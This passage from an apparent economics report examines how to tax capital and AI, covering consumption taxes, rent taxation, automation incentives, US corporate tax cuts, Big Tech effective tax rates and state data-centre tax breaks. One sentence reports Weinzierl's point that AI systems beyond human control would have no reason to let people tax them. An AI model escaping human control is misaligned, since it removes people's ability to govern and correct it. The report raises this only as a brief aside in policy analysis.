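The same assumptions also limit the rate. If machines never wore out, the elasticity of the tax base, e, would be capital's share of income divided by labour's share. The rate at which a worldwide tax raises the most revenue, 1/(1 + e), would then equal labour's share, so it would fall from 60 per cent when capital earns 40 per cent of income to 20 per cent when capital earns 80 per cent. Deductible depreciation raises these revenue-maximising rates, but it also shrinks the tax base. If the machine in the example lost 30 dollars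 of its value a year, like a graphics processor, the 20 per cent tax would raise only 1.1 per cent of output at a capital share of 40 per cent.

Albrecht's further claim, that workers lose more when machines can easily replace them, is doubtful if capital's share starts at the same level. With a starting share of 40 per cent, raising the elasticity of substitution from 1 to 2 makes the tax reduce capital by 20 per cent instead of 11, but wages fall by 4.3 per cent instead of 4.5, because firms cope better with fewer machines. Tax revenue is lower, at 2.3 per cent of output instead of 2.5. In this model, easy substitution hurts workers mainly by raising capital's share before any tax.

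### Where the reply weakens

The last row of the table is hard to believe. A 20 per cent tax on the return cuts output by nearly three quarters, because savers accept nothing below 4 per cent. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *A Simpler Theory of Optimal Capital Taxation*, assume that people also value wealth for its own sake. Such people keep some of their capital when the return falls, so the response is finite and owners bear part of the tax. This seems a better description of billionaires, whose fortunes far exceed anything they are likely to spend. Albrecht also concedes that a fixed required return is a benchmark that may not hold.

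The reply is also weaker if labour's share falls to zero. Albrecht distinguishes a world where capital's share stays at 30 to 40 per cent, one where it rises to perhaps 70 per cent and stops, and one where capital grows without limit. He considers the last a knife-edge case, because machines would have to keep earning more than depreciation plus the savers' minimum return no matter how many there were. For hardware that loses 30 per cent of its value a year, that means a return of at least 33 per cent a year.

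If that did happen, though, people would earn almost no wages, so the tax could hardly reduce them. The pre-tax return would not rise to offset the tax, because it would no longer depend on how scarce machines were. Owners would bear the tax, and it would harm everyone else by slowing growth.

That cost can be large. Suppose machines earn 20 per cent a year after depreciation and their owners spend an amount equal to 4 per cent of their capital each year. A 25 per cent tax on the earnings collects 5 per cent of the capital each year and lets it grow by 11 per cent, while a 10 per cent tax collects 2 per cent and lets it grow by 14 per cent. The higher tax pays for a basic income two and a half times as large at first, but after about 34 years the lower tax pays for a larger one.

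The biggest gap in the reply is that it leaves out rent, the profit above what savers require, which can be taxed without necessarily reducing investment. In Albrecht's model, savers require every dollar of profit, so any tax on profit reduces investment.

Much of today's profit is rent. The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, estimates that about 60 per cent of the corporate tax falls on rents, and Brookings' *Rethinking the incidence of the corporate income tax* cites studies that put the figure at 60 per cent or more. To calculate who pays, the Center assumes that shareholders bear all of the tax on rents and that labour bears half of the rest, which leaves workers with 20 per cent of the total. Top managers may also bear some of the tax on rents. If these assumptions are roughly right, Albrecht's argument applies to about 40 per cent of the American base, but companies can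 still avoid some of the tax on the other 60 per cent by shifting profits.

### Taxing consumption instead

If a tax on the normal return lowers wages or growth, a government could tax consumption instead. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, make the formal case for this in a first stage of automation, when labour becomes less important but people still consume most of what the economy produces.

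A tax on the return to savings takes a larger share of the final sum the longer people save. If savings earn 4 per cent a year and a 25 per cent tax reduces that to 3, someone who saves for ten years has 9 per cent less to spend than without the tax. The gap is 25 per cent after 30 years and 44 per cent after 60. A constant consumption tax takes the same share whenever people spend the money, so it gives them no reason to spend early.

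A permanent consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-time levy of 20 per cent on existing wealth, because everything people earn or own now buys 20 per cent less. Korinek and Lockwood use this equivalence to prove that a government can make some people better off and nobody worse off, with no change in revenue, by abolishing a tax on the normal return to capital, raising the consumption tax and adjusting the wage tax.

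The proof requires that people can borrow freely, that differences in their earning power never change, and that rich and poor respond the same way to the return on saving. Where these conditions fail, some people could lose from the switch. Korinek and Lockwood also note that the economists Diamond and Saez recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

When the consumption tax cannot go high enough, a small tax on the normal return to capital becomes worthwhile as a second-best tool, because even a small tax redistributes income while barely changing how much people save. Evasion, administrative costs and people's ability to do things for themselves instead of buying them all limit the consumption tax rate. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current American tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5 per cent. A basic income costing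 11 per cent of GDP would add another 16 or 17 points.

In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accepted that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy. They still object that it would let ownership of the machines, and the power that comes with it, become more and more concentrated. That is a good reason to tax capital if the aim is to spread ownership, but the consumption tax looks better for funding a basic income, and a company cannot avoid it by moving a factory.

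### Taxing rents, and a second stage

Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily at every stage, because taxing them does not deter investment. But rents are hard to recognise. Suppose ten companies each spend a billion dollars developing an AI model, and only one succeeds, earning 12 billion. Its profit of 11 billion looks like rent, but the ten companies together made only 2 billion. A 50 per cent tax on the winner, with no relief for the nine losers, would take 5.5 billion and leave the ten with a combined loss.

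A tax on rent therefore has to treat gains and losses alike, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to do in practice. A government that cannot tell rent from the normal return may have to tax both at the same rate. If it cannot raise its consumption tax any further, the presence of rent justifies setting that shared rate higher than it otherwise would.

In their second stage, the extreme case from the first section, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn. People consume little of the output, so a consumption tax raises little, and taxing capital becomes the main source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting the capital tax as a harvesting problem, because taxing more now leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year.

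A tax of 4 per cent on the capital stock is much heavier than it sounds, because the stock is far larger than the profit it earns. If 100 dollars of capital grows to 120 in a year, the tax takes 4.80 dollars, which is 24 per cent of the 20 dollars of profit. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent of capital, or nearly two thirds of the profit. The best rate therefore depends heavily on that assumption. The model also assumes a single economy that capital cannot leave, and an AI owner that spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax.

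In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) questions whether taxation would mean anything in that world, since AI systems beyond human control would have no obvious reason to let people tax them. If people were still in control, goods would be so abundant that discouraging some investment would hardly matter.

Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, also thinks the first stage would require less upheaval. Most rich countries already tax consumption, and American tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Governments also tax capital widely despite the theory. Weinzierl suggests that they do so because it makes people see the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that could outweigh the lost investment. This is plausible, and legitimacy would matter more if AI made a few owners enormously rich, but it doesn't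 help governments set the rate. Weinzierl is more worried about displaced workers and doubts that a basic income would serve them well. As one alternative, he proposes subsidising work, including tasks that people find meaningful but that are unpaid today.

### What the tax does to inequality

The survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is more favourable to capital taxes, because it judges policies by how equally they spread income. In its model, an equal payment to everyone leaves the gaps between people's incomes unchanged, so the effect of a basic income depends on the tax that funds it, and a tax on capital narrows the gaps. If nearly all income came from capital and the government paid out all the revenue equally, a 30 per cent tax would leave ownership as unequal as before but reduce every income gap by 30 per cent. A gap of a million dollars a year, for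 example, would shrink to 700,000.

A tax on AI services, such as a tax on each token (the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use), could reduce inequality faster at first, because ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. In the model, this effect fades because software is easy to copy and hardware is not, so in the long run the income goes to the owners of chips and robots. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes optimal when people who do cognitive work start to consider switching to manual jobs.

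The survey's model leaves out how owners respond to the tax, although the survey warns that without international cooperation, technology companies would use tax havens to avoid it. The survey doesn't conflict with Albrecht's result, because a tax could reduce inequality and still leave the poorest people with less.

### Why a profit tax may not slow automation

Some people want to tax automation to slow it down. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a proportional tax on profits would not do this. In the paper's model, companies automate too much because workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but its rivals lose most of the spending that the worker cuts back.

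Let s be the saving from automating a task, ℓ the spending that the industry loses as a result, and N the number of companies. Each company bears only ℓ/N of the loss. Automation also gets harder as it proceeds, so the next task costs an extra kα to automate once a company has automated a share α of its tasks. The company stops when the next task no longer adds to profit:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0

With a tax at rate t, the company keeps 1 − t of the gain from the next task:

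(1 − t)(s − ℓ/N − kα) = 0

The factor 1 − t cancels. A tax makes every profitable task less profitable, but it doesn't make any of them unprofitable.

With one set of values from the paper, scaled to a wage of 100 dollars per task, AI does a task for 30 dollars, so the saving, s, is 70 dollars. The industry has seven companies and loses 35 dollars of spending per automated task, and k is 100. Each company automates 65 per cent of its tasks at any profit tax rate below 100 per cent. If the companies could act together, they would automate 35 per cent.

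Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see the profit tax as a failure because it does not reduce automation. They prefer a charge of 30 dollars per automated task, which would cut automation from 65 to 35 per cent. For a government that wants revenue, however, it is an advantage that the profit tax leaves automation unchanged. The difficulty is that competition shrinks the tax base in the model. Automation adds only 1.6 dollars of profit per job at 65 per cent, compared with 6.1 dollars at 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that profits would fall in this way only if AI displaced workers faster and on a larger scale than it had so far.

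The tax cancels out only if companies can deduct their costs at the same rate at which their gains are taxed. If they could not deduct the cost of fitting AI into their work, a 25 per cent tax would lower automation in the example from 65 to 49 per cent. The model has only one period, so it leaves out the normal return that investors require while they wait for a machine to pay for itself. The tax would still cancel out if companies could deduct the full cost of a machine immediately, as in the server example in the first section. When they must spread the deduction over several years, the deduction is worth less, and a higher tax rate makes some machines unprofitable.

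It also depends on companies being unable to move. Suppose a company can earn 100 dollars at home, taxed at 25 per cent, or 90 dollars abroad, taxed at 15 per cent. It keeps 75 dollars if it stays and 76.50 if it leaves. Because the tax rates differ, the company moves to the place where it earns less before tax.

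## The American tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and what investment did

Laws passed in 2017 and 2025 let American companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. The 2017 law, which economists have studied closely, also cut the corporate tax rate. The 2025 law helps explain why the companies building AI infrastructure now pay so little tax on very large profits.

### What the laws changed

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 lowered the federal corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent. It also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, where earlier rules had let them deduct half at once and the rest over several years. To limit the lost revenue, Congress scheduled the full deduction to shrink from 2023 and required companies to spread deductions for research costs over at least five years from 2022, rather than taking them immediately. The section on profits kept inside companies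 covers the act's changes to the tax on foreign earnings.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 kept the rate at 21 per cent and permanently restored both deductions. They apply from 20 January 2025 for equipment and 1 January 2025 for domestic research, according to the tax note in Amazon's annual report (edgar.tools, *Income Taxes*). BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know* lists AI hardware, electrical systems and cooling among the parts of a data centre that can qualify for the equipment deduction.

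Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that companies would claim $16 billion of tax breaks on spending from before the 2025 law passed, according to Common Dreams. The law also let companies deduct the rest of the research costs whose deductions they had been spreading over several years since 2022. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, object that a tax break cannot encourage research that has already been done.

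### A server that costs 100 dollars

A profitable company that expenses a 100-dollar server at 21 per cent saves 21 dollars of tax, so it has spent 79 of its own. Suppose the server brings in Y dollars over a year and is then worthless. As in the first section's example, the tax leaves the company's return unchanged, since for each dollar it put in it gets back

0.79Y / 79 = Y / 100

The table shows what the state gains, assuming a normal return of 8 per cent.

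| | Server earning the normal return | Server earning rent as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash after a year | 108.00 | 130.00 |
| Tax at 21% | 22.68 | 27.30 |
| Company keeps | 85.32 | 102.70 |
| Return on its 79 dollars | 8% | 30% |
| Tax in today's money | 21.00 | 25.28 |
| The same, minus the state's 21 dollars | 0.00 | 4.28 |

On the first server, the state gets back only what it put in plus the normal return. On the second, it gains 4.28 dollars, which is 21 per cent of the rent of 20.37 (130 divided by 1.08, minus 100). A government that can borrow at 4 per cent would also gain slightly on the first server, but only as compensation for sharing the risk.

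Spreading the deduction over several years brings the normal return back into the tax. Let z be the value today of the deductions on one dollar of equipment, and τ the tax rate. To be worth buying, a machine must then earn more than it would without a tax, by a factor of

(1 − τz) / (1 − τ)

With expensing, z is 1 and the factor is 1 at any tax rate. If the company instead deducts a fifth of the cost each year for five years, z is about 0.8 at a discount rate of 8 per cent. The machine then has to earn 5.3 per cent more than it would without the tax if the tax rate is 21 per cent, 7.8 per cent more if it is 28 per cent and 10.8 per cent more if it is 35 per cent.

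Deductible interest turns this neutral treatment into a subsidy. Say the company borrows its 79 dollars at 8 per cent. After a year it owes the lender 85.32, which is what it keeps after tax from the server that earns 108. But it also deducts 6.32 of interest, which saves 1.33 in tax. The owners make 1.33 dollars with none of their own money, on a server that would only break even without a tax. With the loan, any server that earns more than 6.32 per cent is worth buying, even though the interest rate is 8 per cent. If the lender owes tax on the interest, the government recovers some of the subsidy, but pension funds and many foreign lenders owe none. American law also caps the interest that a large company can deduct at 30 per cent of a measure of its earnings.

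### What companies did after 2017

Every American corporation faced the new law at the same time, so comparing investment before and after 2017 cannot separate the effect of the tax cut from everything else that happened. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2024) instead compares companies that gained different amounts from the law. A company with large losses or credits gained little from a lower rate, and one whose equipment already qualified for fast deductions gained little from expensing. The paper uses the tax returns of mid-size and large corporations to calculate how the law changed each company's taxes, then compares how much the companies invested.

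Companies with the average tax change increased domestic investment by 20 per cent relative to companies with no change. A separate comparison of listed American companies with similar foreign ones showed a rise in investment of about 15 per cent in the first two years.

The effect on the whole economy was smaller. In the study's model, the stock of domestic corporate capital ends up 7.2 per cent higher in the long run, with a 95 per cent range from 1.9 to 12.5. A comparison between companies leaves out anything that affects all of them, such as a general rise in wages. When all companies want more machines, they compete for the same workers, and wages rise by about 0.9 per cent, which makes further investment less profitable.

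The 2017 law reduced corporate tax revenue by 41 per cent, before accounting for changes in behaviour. Growth changed that figure by less than two percentage points over the first ten years, partly because companies that invest more also deduct more. In the longer run, the loss is still about a third of the earlier revenue.

Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick (2024) review the research in *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* and put the rise in total corporate investment at 11 per cent. They found that labour income rose by less than 1,000 dollars per employee, below what the 2017 law's supporters had advertised. Corporate tax receipts recovered strongly after 2020, but profits had soared by then for reasons economists have not settled, so the recovery doesn't show that the cut paid for itself.

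The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* reviews the studies and concludes that, as a whole, they do not demonstrate significant effects on the economy. In a 2023 poll of leading American economists, 30 per cent agreed that the law had substantially raised the corporate capital stock, 33 per cent disagreed and the rest were uncertain. An effect at the lower end of the estimated range, 1.9 per cent, would be hard to notice in national statistics. On balance, the studies support a moderate rise in investment, but the fall in revenue is much more certain.

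Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2022) studied who gained from the 2017 tax cut by comparing corporations that pay the corporate tax with S corporations of similar size, whose profits are taxed as their owners' income and which therefore missed the rate cut. Pay rose for executives and for the best-paid tenth of employees in each company, but did not change for the other nine tenths. Their estimate of the effect on investment is very close to that of Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, who used a different sample and comparison, and this agreement makes both estimates more believable.

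The effects of expensing alone can be studied over a longer period, because Congress allowed partial expensing in the recessions of the 2000s. Zwick and Mahon (2017) compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, for which an immediate deduction is worth most, with those that buy short-lived equipment. The policy raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10 per cent in 2001–2004 and 17 per cent in 2008–2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, and companies responded mainly when the deduction saved them cash immediately.

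### What a tax rise would do

In the model of the 2017 law, the lower rate by itself raised domestic capital by about 3.5 per cent after 15 years, and expensing raised it by about 2 per cent. The rate cut cost more revenue for each dollar of new investment because it also lowered the tax on economic rent and on machines that companies already owned. A government that needs money should therefore lose less investment per dollar raised if it increases the rate and keeps expensing than if it keeps the lower rate and ends expensing.

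These numbers give a rough value for the part of the tax base's elasticity that comes from investment. The 2017 cut raised the share of profit that companies keep from 65 to 79 per cent, an increase of 22 per cent. If taxable profit moves in line with capital, capital growth of 3.5 per cent implies an elasticity of a little under 0.2. Many companies received a smaller cut than the headline rate suggests, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. With an elasticity of 0.2, raising the rate from 21 to 28 per cent would increase revenue by 31 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if investment did not respond. Companies booking more profit abroad would reduce revenue further, and this effect could easily be larger than that of investment.

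The evidence on pay suggests that executives and well-paid employees would bear much of any share of a corporate tax rise that falls on employees. Zwick and Mahon's results suggest that ending expensing would hurt small firms more than the very large firms that buy most AI servers.

Raising the rate may not simply reverse the effects of a cut, however, partly because companies deduct a server at the rate in force when they buy it and pay tax on its earnings at the later rate. If the rate rises from 21 to 28 per cent in between, the company in the example spends 79 dollars after the deduction and keeps 72 per cent of 108 dollars, or 77.76, so it loses money even though the server earned the normal return. If the rate instead falls from 35 to 21 per cent, the company spends 65 dollars and keeps 85.32, a return of 31 per cent. A rise that companies expect can therefore discourage investment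 even with full expensing. An unexpected rise collects money from machines they have already bought, but governments can surprise companies only so often.

Capital also shrinks only as fast as it wears out. But graphics processors wear out quickly, so an AI company can reduce its capital in a country about as quickly as it built it up. The American evidence covers rates between 21 and 35 per cent, so it is a weak guide to the effects of a 50 per cent rate, at which moving abroad would save much more tax.

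### What the AI companies pay

The table shows profits and taxes in billions of dollars, for the year to June 2026 at Microsoft and for 2025 at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The last column covers federal tax for the year, excluding tax the company expects to pay later. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists these rates from ITEP's data.

| Company | Profit before tax | Income tax paid worldwide | Paid, as a share of profit | American profit | Federal tax, as a share of American profit |
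| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 165.9 | 21.2 | 12.8% | 103.6 | 2.4% |
| Alphabet | 158.8 | 21.5 | 13.6% | 143.6 | 7.9% |
| Amazon | 97.3 | 8.3 | 8.5% | 89.5 | 1.4% |
| Meta | 85.9 | 7.6 | 8.8% | 79 | 3.6% |

The cash a company pays in tax during a year can differ considerably from the tax it owes for that year. Microsoft paid the federal government 6.2 billion dollars during its fiscal year but owed only 2.5 billion for that year. Amazon's federal payments fell from 7.6 to 2.8 billion dollars between 2024 and 2025, while its American profit rose from 62 to 90 billion. Amazon attributed the fall to the new deductions for equipment and research, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Law's Tax Breaks Help Amazon Slash Its US Tax Payments* (2026).

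ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) measures the gap between each company's federal tax and 21 per cent of its American profit. The gap was 18.7 billion dollars at Microsoft, 18.4 billion at Alphabet, 17.4 billion at Amazon, 13.7 billion at Meta and 6.8 billion at Nvidia. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, so it has much less equipment to deduct.

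Annual reports show roughly how much of each gap comes from equipment, because companies must record the tax they have postponed by deducting the cost of equipment faster than it wears out. That postponed tax grew by 12.0 billion dollars at Microsoft, 6.9 billion at Amazon and 3.3 billion at Alphabet. Measured against ITEP's figures, these increases explain about 64 per cent of the gap at Microsoft, 40 per cent at Amazon and 18 per cent at Alphabet. The shares are approximate because the postponed amounts include some state and foreign tax.

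Wamhoff and Gardner put the combined 2025 gap for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla at nearly 51 billion dollars. Of that, 15.3 billion came from faster equipment deductions, 13.8 billion from catch-up deductions for past research, 9.7 billion from deductions for employees' stock options and 8.8 billion from a research credit. The catch-up deductions will run out, so some of the fall in these companies' tax is temporary.

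Another part of the gap comes from gains on investments rather than from expensing. When shares that a company owns rise in value, it often has to report the gain as profit straight away, but it owes tax only when it sells them. Postponed tax on investments grew by 5.3 billion dollars at Alphabet in 2025 and by 11.0 billion at Amazon. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported 53.4 billion dollars of non-operating income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon's tax will look very low next to such profits, whatever the rules for expensing servers.

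A federal minimum tax does little to close the gap, because Congress exempted fast deductions for equipment. The tax is 15 per cent of the profit that companies report to their shareholders, and it applies to companies whose reported profit averages more than a billion dollars a year. It could still have reduced the benefit of the catch-up deductions for research. Meta recorded a charge of 15.93 billion dollars in 2025, mostly because it expected the minimum tax to stop it from using tax savings it had been counting on. In early 2026 the Treasury relaxed the rule, and Meta (2026) reversed 8.03 billion dollars of the charge. The charge raised the tax rate in Meta's accounts to 30 per cent for 2025, although the tax it paid that year fell from 10.6 to 7.6 billion dollars.

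### Is it only a matter of timing?

Amazon argues that deducting costs sooner changes when it pays tax, but not how much it pays in the end. That is correct for a single server, leaving aside the value of having the money earlier. It does not apply in the same way to a company that buys more servers every year, because the company keeps getting new deductions before the old ones run out.

Suppose a company's spending on servers grows by 20 per cent a year. Expensing, which means deducting a server's full cost in the year of purchase, lets the company deduct an extra 28 per cent of the current year's spending compared with spreading each server's cost evenly over five years. At a rate of 21 per cent, that lowers its tax by 5.9 dollars for every 100 dollars it spends on servers for as long as the growth lasts. If spending levels off, the yearly saving disappears within about four years. The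 government collects the postponed tax only when spending falls.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would deny expensing to most AI data centres. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) estimate for the Tax Foundation that the bill would raise 29.9 billion dollars over ten years, or 18.2 billion after allowing for a smaller economy. The yearly revenue starts at 6.9 billion dollars and turns negative from 2034, which they take as proof that the bill mainly brings tax forward. But the negative years depend on their assumption that the affected investment grows by 20.5 per cent a year until 2030 and then declines. If investment kept growing, the bill would keep raising money.

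Neither version would raise nearly enough to fund a basic income. The bill would raise an average of about 3 billion dollars a year, and Nayebi's basic income would cost 3.1 trillion. Even ending every federal tax break that ITEP counts at the six largest recipients would raise 83 billion, less than 3 per cent of the cost.

It is still unclear how much extra investment the 2025 law has caused. The companies were increasing their spending on AI before it passed. Microsoft's depreciation, which reflects earlier purchases, had already risen from 15.2 billion dollars in its 2024 financial year to 22.0 billion in 2025, and it reached 34.3 billion in 2026. Wamhoff and Gardner think that fast deductions most likely reward investments that companies would have made anyway. Research on earlier tax cuts contradicts this for companies in general, but the claim is plausible for a few very large ones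 that expect high profits from AI and are competing with one another to build.

### Developers that make no profit yet

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, as Ramzanali notes. Their losses will also reduce their tax for some time after they become profitable. Under the 2017 rules, a company can carry a loss forward indefinitely, but can use it to offset at most 80 per cent of its taxable income in any one year. It cannot use the loss to reclaim tax from earlier years.

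Take a developer that loses 10 billion dollars a year for four years and then starts to earn money. The amounts are in billions.

| Year | Profit | Earlier losses deducted | Taxable profit | Tax at 21% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | −10 each year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 30 | 16 | 14 | 2.94 |
| 8 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 6.30 |

Over the first seven years, the developer earns 20 billion dollars net of losses and pays 4.2 billion in tax, exactly 21 per cent. Without the carry-forward, it would pay 12.6 billion, or 63 per cent of its net earnings. The carry-forward is therefore reasonable, and a tax that falls only on rent has to include something like it.

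The carry-forward is still worth less than an immediate deduction because the losses earn no interest. A profitable company that buys a 100-dollar server saves 21 dollars in tax at once. If an unprofitable developer has to wait five years for the same saving, it is worth 14.29 dollars today at a discount rate of 8 per cent, and if the developer goes bankrupt first, it may never receive it. Expensing therefore favours Microsoft or Alphabet over a younger competitor. The competitor can recover some of the difference by renting computing power from a profitable cloud company, which takes the deduction immediately and may pass on part of the benefit through a lower price.

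The delay is a problem for a government that wants to pay a basic income from these profits, because displaced workers would need support from the beginning. In the example, the government collects nothing for four years and then only 4.2 per cent of the developer's profit in each of the next two.

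## American states competing for data centres

A company can escape a state's tax by building across the state line, whereas escaping a federal tax rise means investing abroad. If tax differences affect where companies put the machines behind AI, the effect should therefore appear between American states. Most state governments seem to believe that it does. News From The States reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counts 38 states with tax incentives specifically for data centres.

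### What the states give up

The main incentive states offer is an exemption from sales tax on equipment. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, has offered one since 2010. It covers servers, cooling and backup generators, and applies each time a company replaces them. To qualify, a company normally has to invest at least 150 million dollars and create 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission describes these terms in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024).

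Without the exemption, the state and local governments would together charge about 6 per cent. A company owes sales tax on a server whether or not the server makes a profit, but the effect on investment is comparable to that of a profit tax, because the server has to earn 6 per cent more to be worth buying. By the previous section's formula, a corporate tax of about 23 per cent would have the same effect if companies deducted the server's cost over five years. Because federal law lets them deduct it at once, a 6 per cent sales tax probably discourages a barely profitable data centre more than the federal corporate tax does.

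Counties and cities also tax computers every year as property, and some have cut their rates to attract data centres. JLARC calculates that a Virginia county could collect between 0.4 and 10.8 million dollars over five years on 150 million dollars of equipment, depending on the county. That difference is larger than the roughly 9 million dollars that the sales tax exemption saves on the same equipment. Oregon exempts some rural projects from property tax on new buildings and machinery for up to 15 years. Data centres hold 12 of the programme's 17 current exemptions, according to a presentation by Albertine and Held.

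These tax breaks have cost far more than officials expected. When Virginia widened its exemption to cover chillers and backup equipment, officials forecast a loss of 2.8 million dollars for fiscal 2012 (Cardinal News, 2026). Data centres reported saving 1.29 billion dollars in fiscal 2024 and 1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The 2025 savings equal 1.2 million dollars for each of the 1,610 jobs the data centres added that year.

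Ohio had projected that its tax exemption for data centres would cost 136 million dollars in fiscal 2025 and 142 million in fiscal 2026. The exemption cost 554 million in 2024 and nearly 1.6 billion in 2025, according to *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers* (Seattle DJC, 2026). The Texas exemption costs more than a billion dollars a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). The cost of such an exemption grows with the amount companies buy, so the AI boom raised it without any new vote.

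### Would the data centres have gone elsewhere?

How much of that money Virginia has lost depends on how many of the data centres would have come anyway. In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), JLARC estimated that the exemption was responsible for up to 90 per cent of the economic activity of the data centres using it.

JLARC estimated the exemption's effect from its size, without observing companies choosing other states. It calculated that the exemption, worth about 400 million dollars from 2010 to 2017, equalled 21 per cent of the data centres' estimated operating costs over 20 years. It then used a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had built from research on incentives across the country to estimate what share of activity an incentive of that size causes. JLARC warned that this method ignores every other reason for choosing a site, and that nobody can verify executives'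 motives.

The 21 per cent figure is probably misleading. Relief from a tax of about 6 per cent cannot save 21 per cent of any total that includes the taxed equipment, so JLARC's figure for operating costs must leave out most of the servers, which are the largest expense. In the same JLARC report, the exemption was worth only 3.3 per cent of capital investment, and the Department of Taxation's figures for fiscal 2025 give 4 per cent. Bartik's own 2018 review of the research, *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, concluded that typical incentives decide between 2 and 25 per cent of the investments that receive them. The share may well be higher for data centres, which get larger incentives than most businesses and can choose among more places, but 90 per cent looks like an upper limit.

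JLARC's interviews are consistent with its estimate. All the data centre representatives it spoke to said the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs, though they had an interest in saying so. JLARC's 2024 report also notes that the main American data centre markets are all in states that exempt servers or have no sales tax, except for those in California and northern New Jersey, which are small for the number of customers nearby. Land and electricity are expensive in both places, however, so tax may not be why those markets are small.

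The Department of Taxation kept the 90 per cent share and calculated that the exemption had left Virginia and its localities 1.25 billion dollars better off. The table repeats this calculation with lower shares. Its figures are in billions of dollars and cover investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and the five years of revenue that follow each.

| Share that would have gone elsewhere | Revenue with the exemption | Revenue without it | Gain from the exemption |
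| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.11 | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 2.11 | 2.14 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 4.29 | −2.18 |
| 25% | 2.11 | 6.43 | −4.32 |

Virginia's exemption pays for itself only if about three quarters of the investment would otherwise have gone to other states. Even then, most of the gain goes to local governments, which collect the property taxes. In 2019, JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, assumed that 90 per cent of the investment would otherwise have gone elsewhere and found that the state got back 72 cents for each dollar of exemption. In 2024, it put the figure at 48 cents. Loudoun County, which has about half of Virginia's data centres, gets 31 per cent of its tax revenue from them.

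### Evidence from other businesses

Studies of ordinary companies cover many more tax changes and track where the companies went. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Giroud and Rauh, 2019) uses census records of American firms that operate in several states. It compares how a firm's workplaces changed in a state that altered its taxes with how the same firm's workplaces changed elsewhere. Among companies that pay corporate tax, both employment and the number of workplaces had an elasticity of between −0.4 and −0.5 with respect to the tax. Companies whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits did not respond to the corporate rate, which suggests that the tax itself caused the change.

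About half of the effect came from firms moving activity to other states. Capital responded 36 per cent less than employment did, and the response was strongest in industries that can easily operate anywhere. Data centres are nearly all capital but can serve customers in other states, so these results don't show whether data centres are more or less mobile than the average business.

In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016) studied changes in state tax rates and in the formulas that divide a company's national profit among states. When the share of profit that companies keep rose by 1 per cent, the number of local establishments rose by 3 to 4 per cent over ten years. They estimated that company owners received about 40 per cent of the gain, workers 30 to 35 per cent and landowners 25 to 30 per cent. Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac (2023) later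 showed that this split depends on assumptions that the data cannot test, because the companies attracted by a tax cut differ in productivity from those already there.

German municipalities provide cleaner evidence because each sets its own rate of local business tax, while national law defines the taxable profit. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018), in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, linked 6,800 municipal tax changes over 20 years to records of individual workers' pay. Workers bore about half of the tax through lower wages, and low-skilled, young and female workers lost most. In the evidence on the American tax cut of 2017, by contrast, only executives and the best-paid tenth of employees gained. The findings may differ because pay bargaining works differently in the two countries, or because a tax rise need not have the opposite effect of a cut.

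In the simplest model of mobile capital, workers bear the whole tax. The American and German estimates both put workers' share far lower, even for places a short drive apart. A data centre also employs few people whose wages could fall. A typical one of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, though some 1,500 people work on the site at the peak of construction. If a tax drove the data centre away, the main losers would probably be construction workers, landowners and the county treasury.

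### Power, land and time

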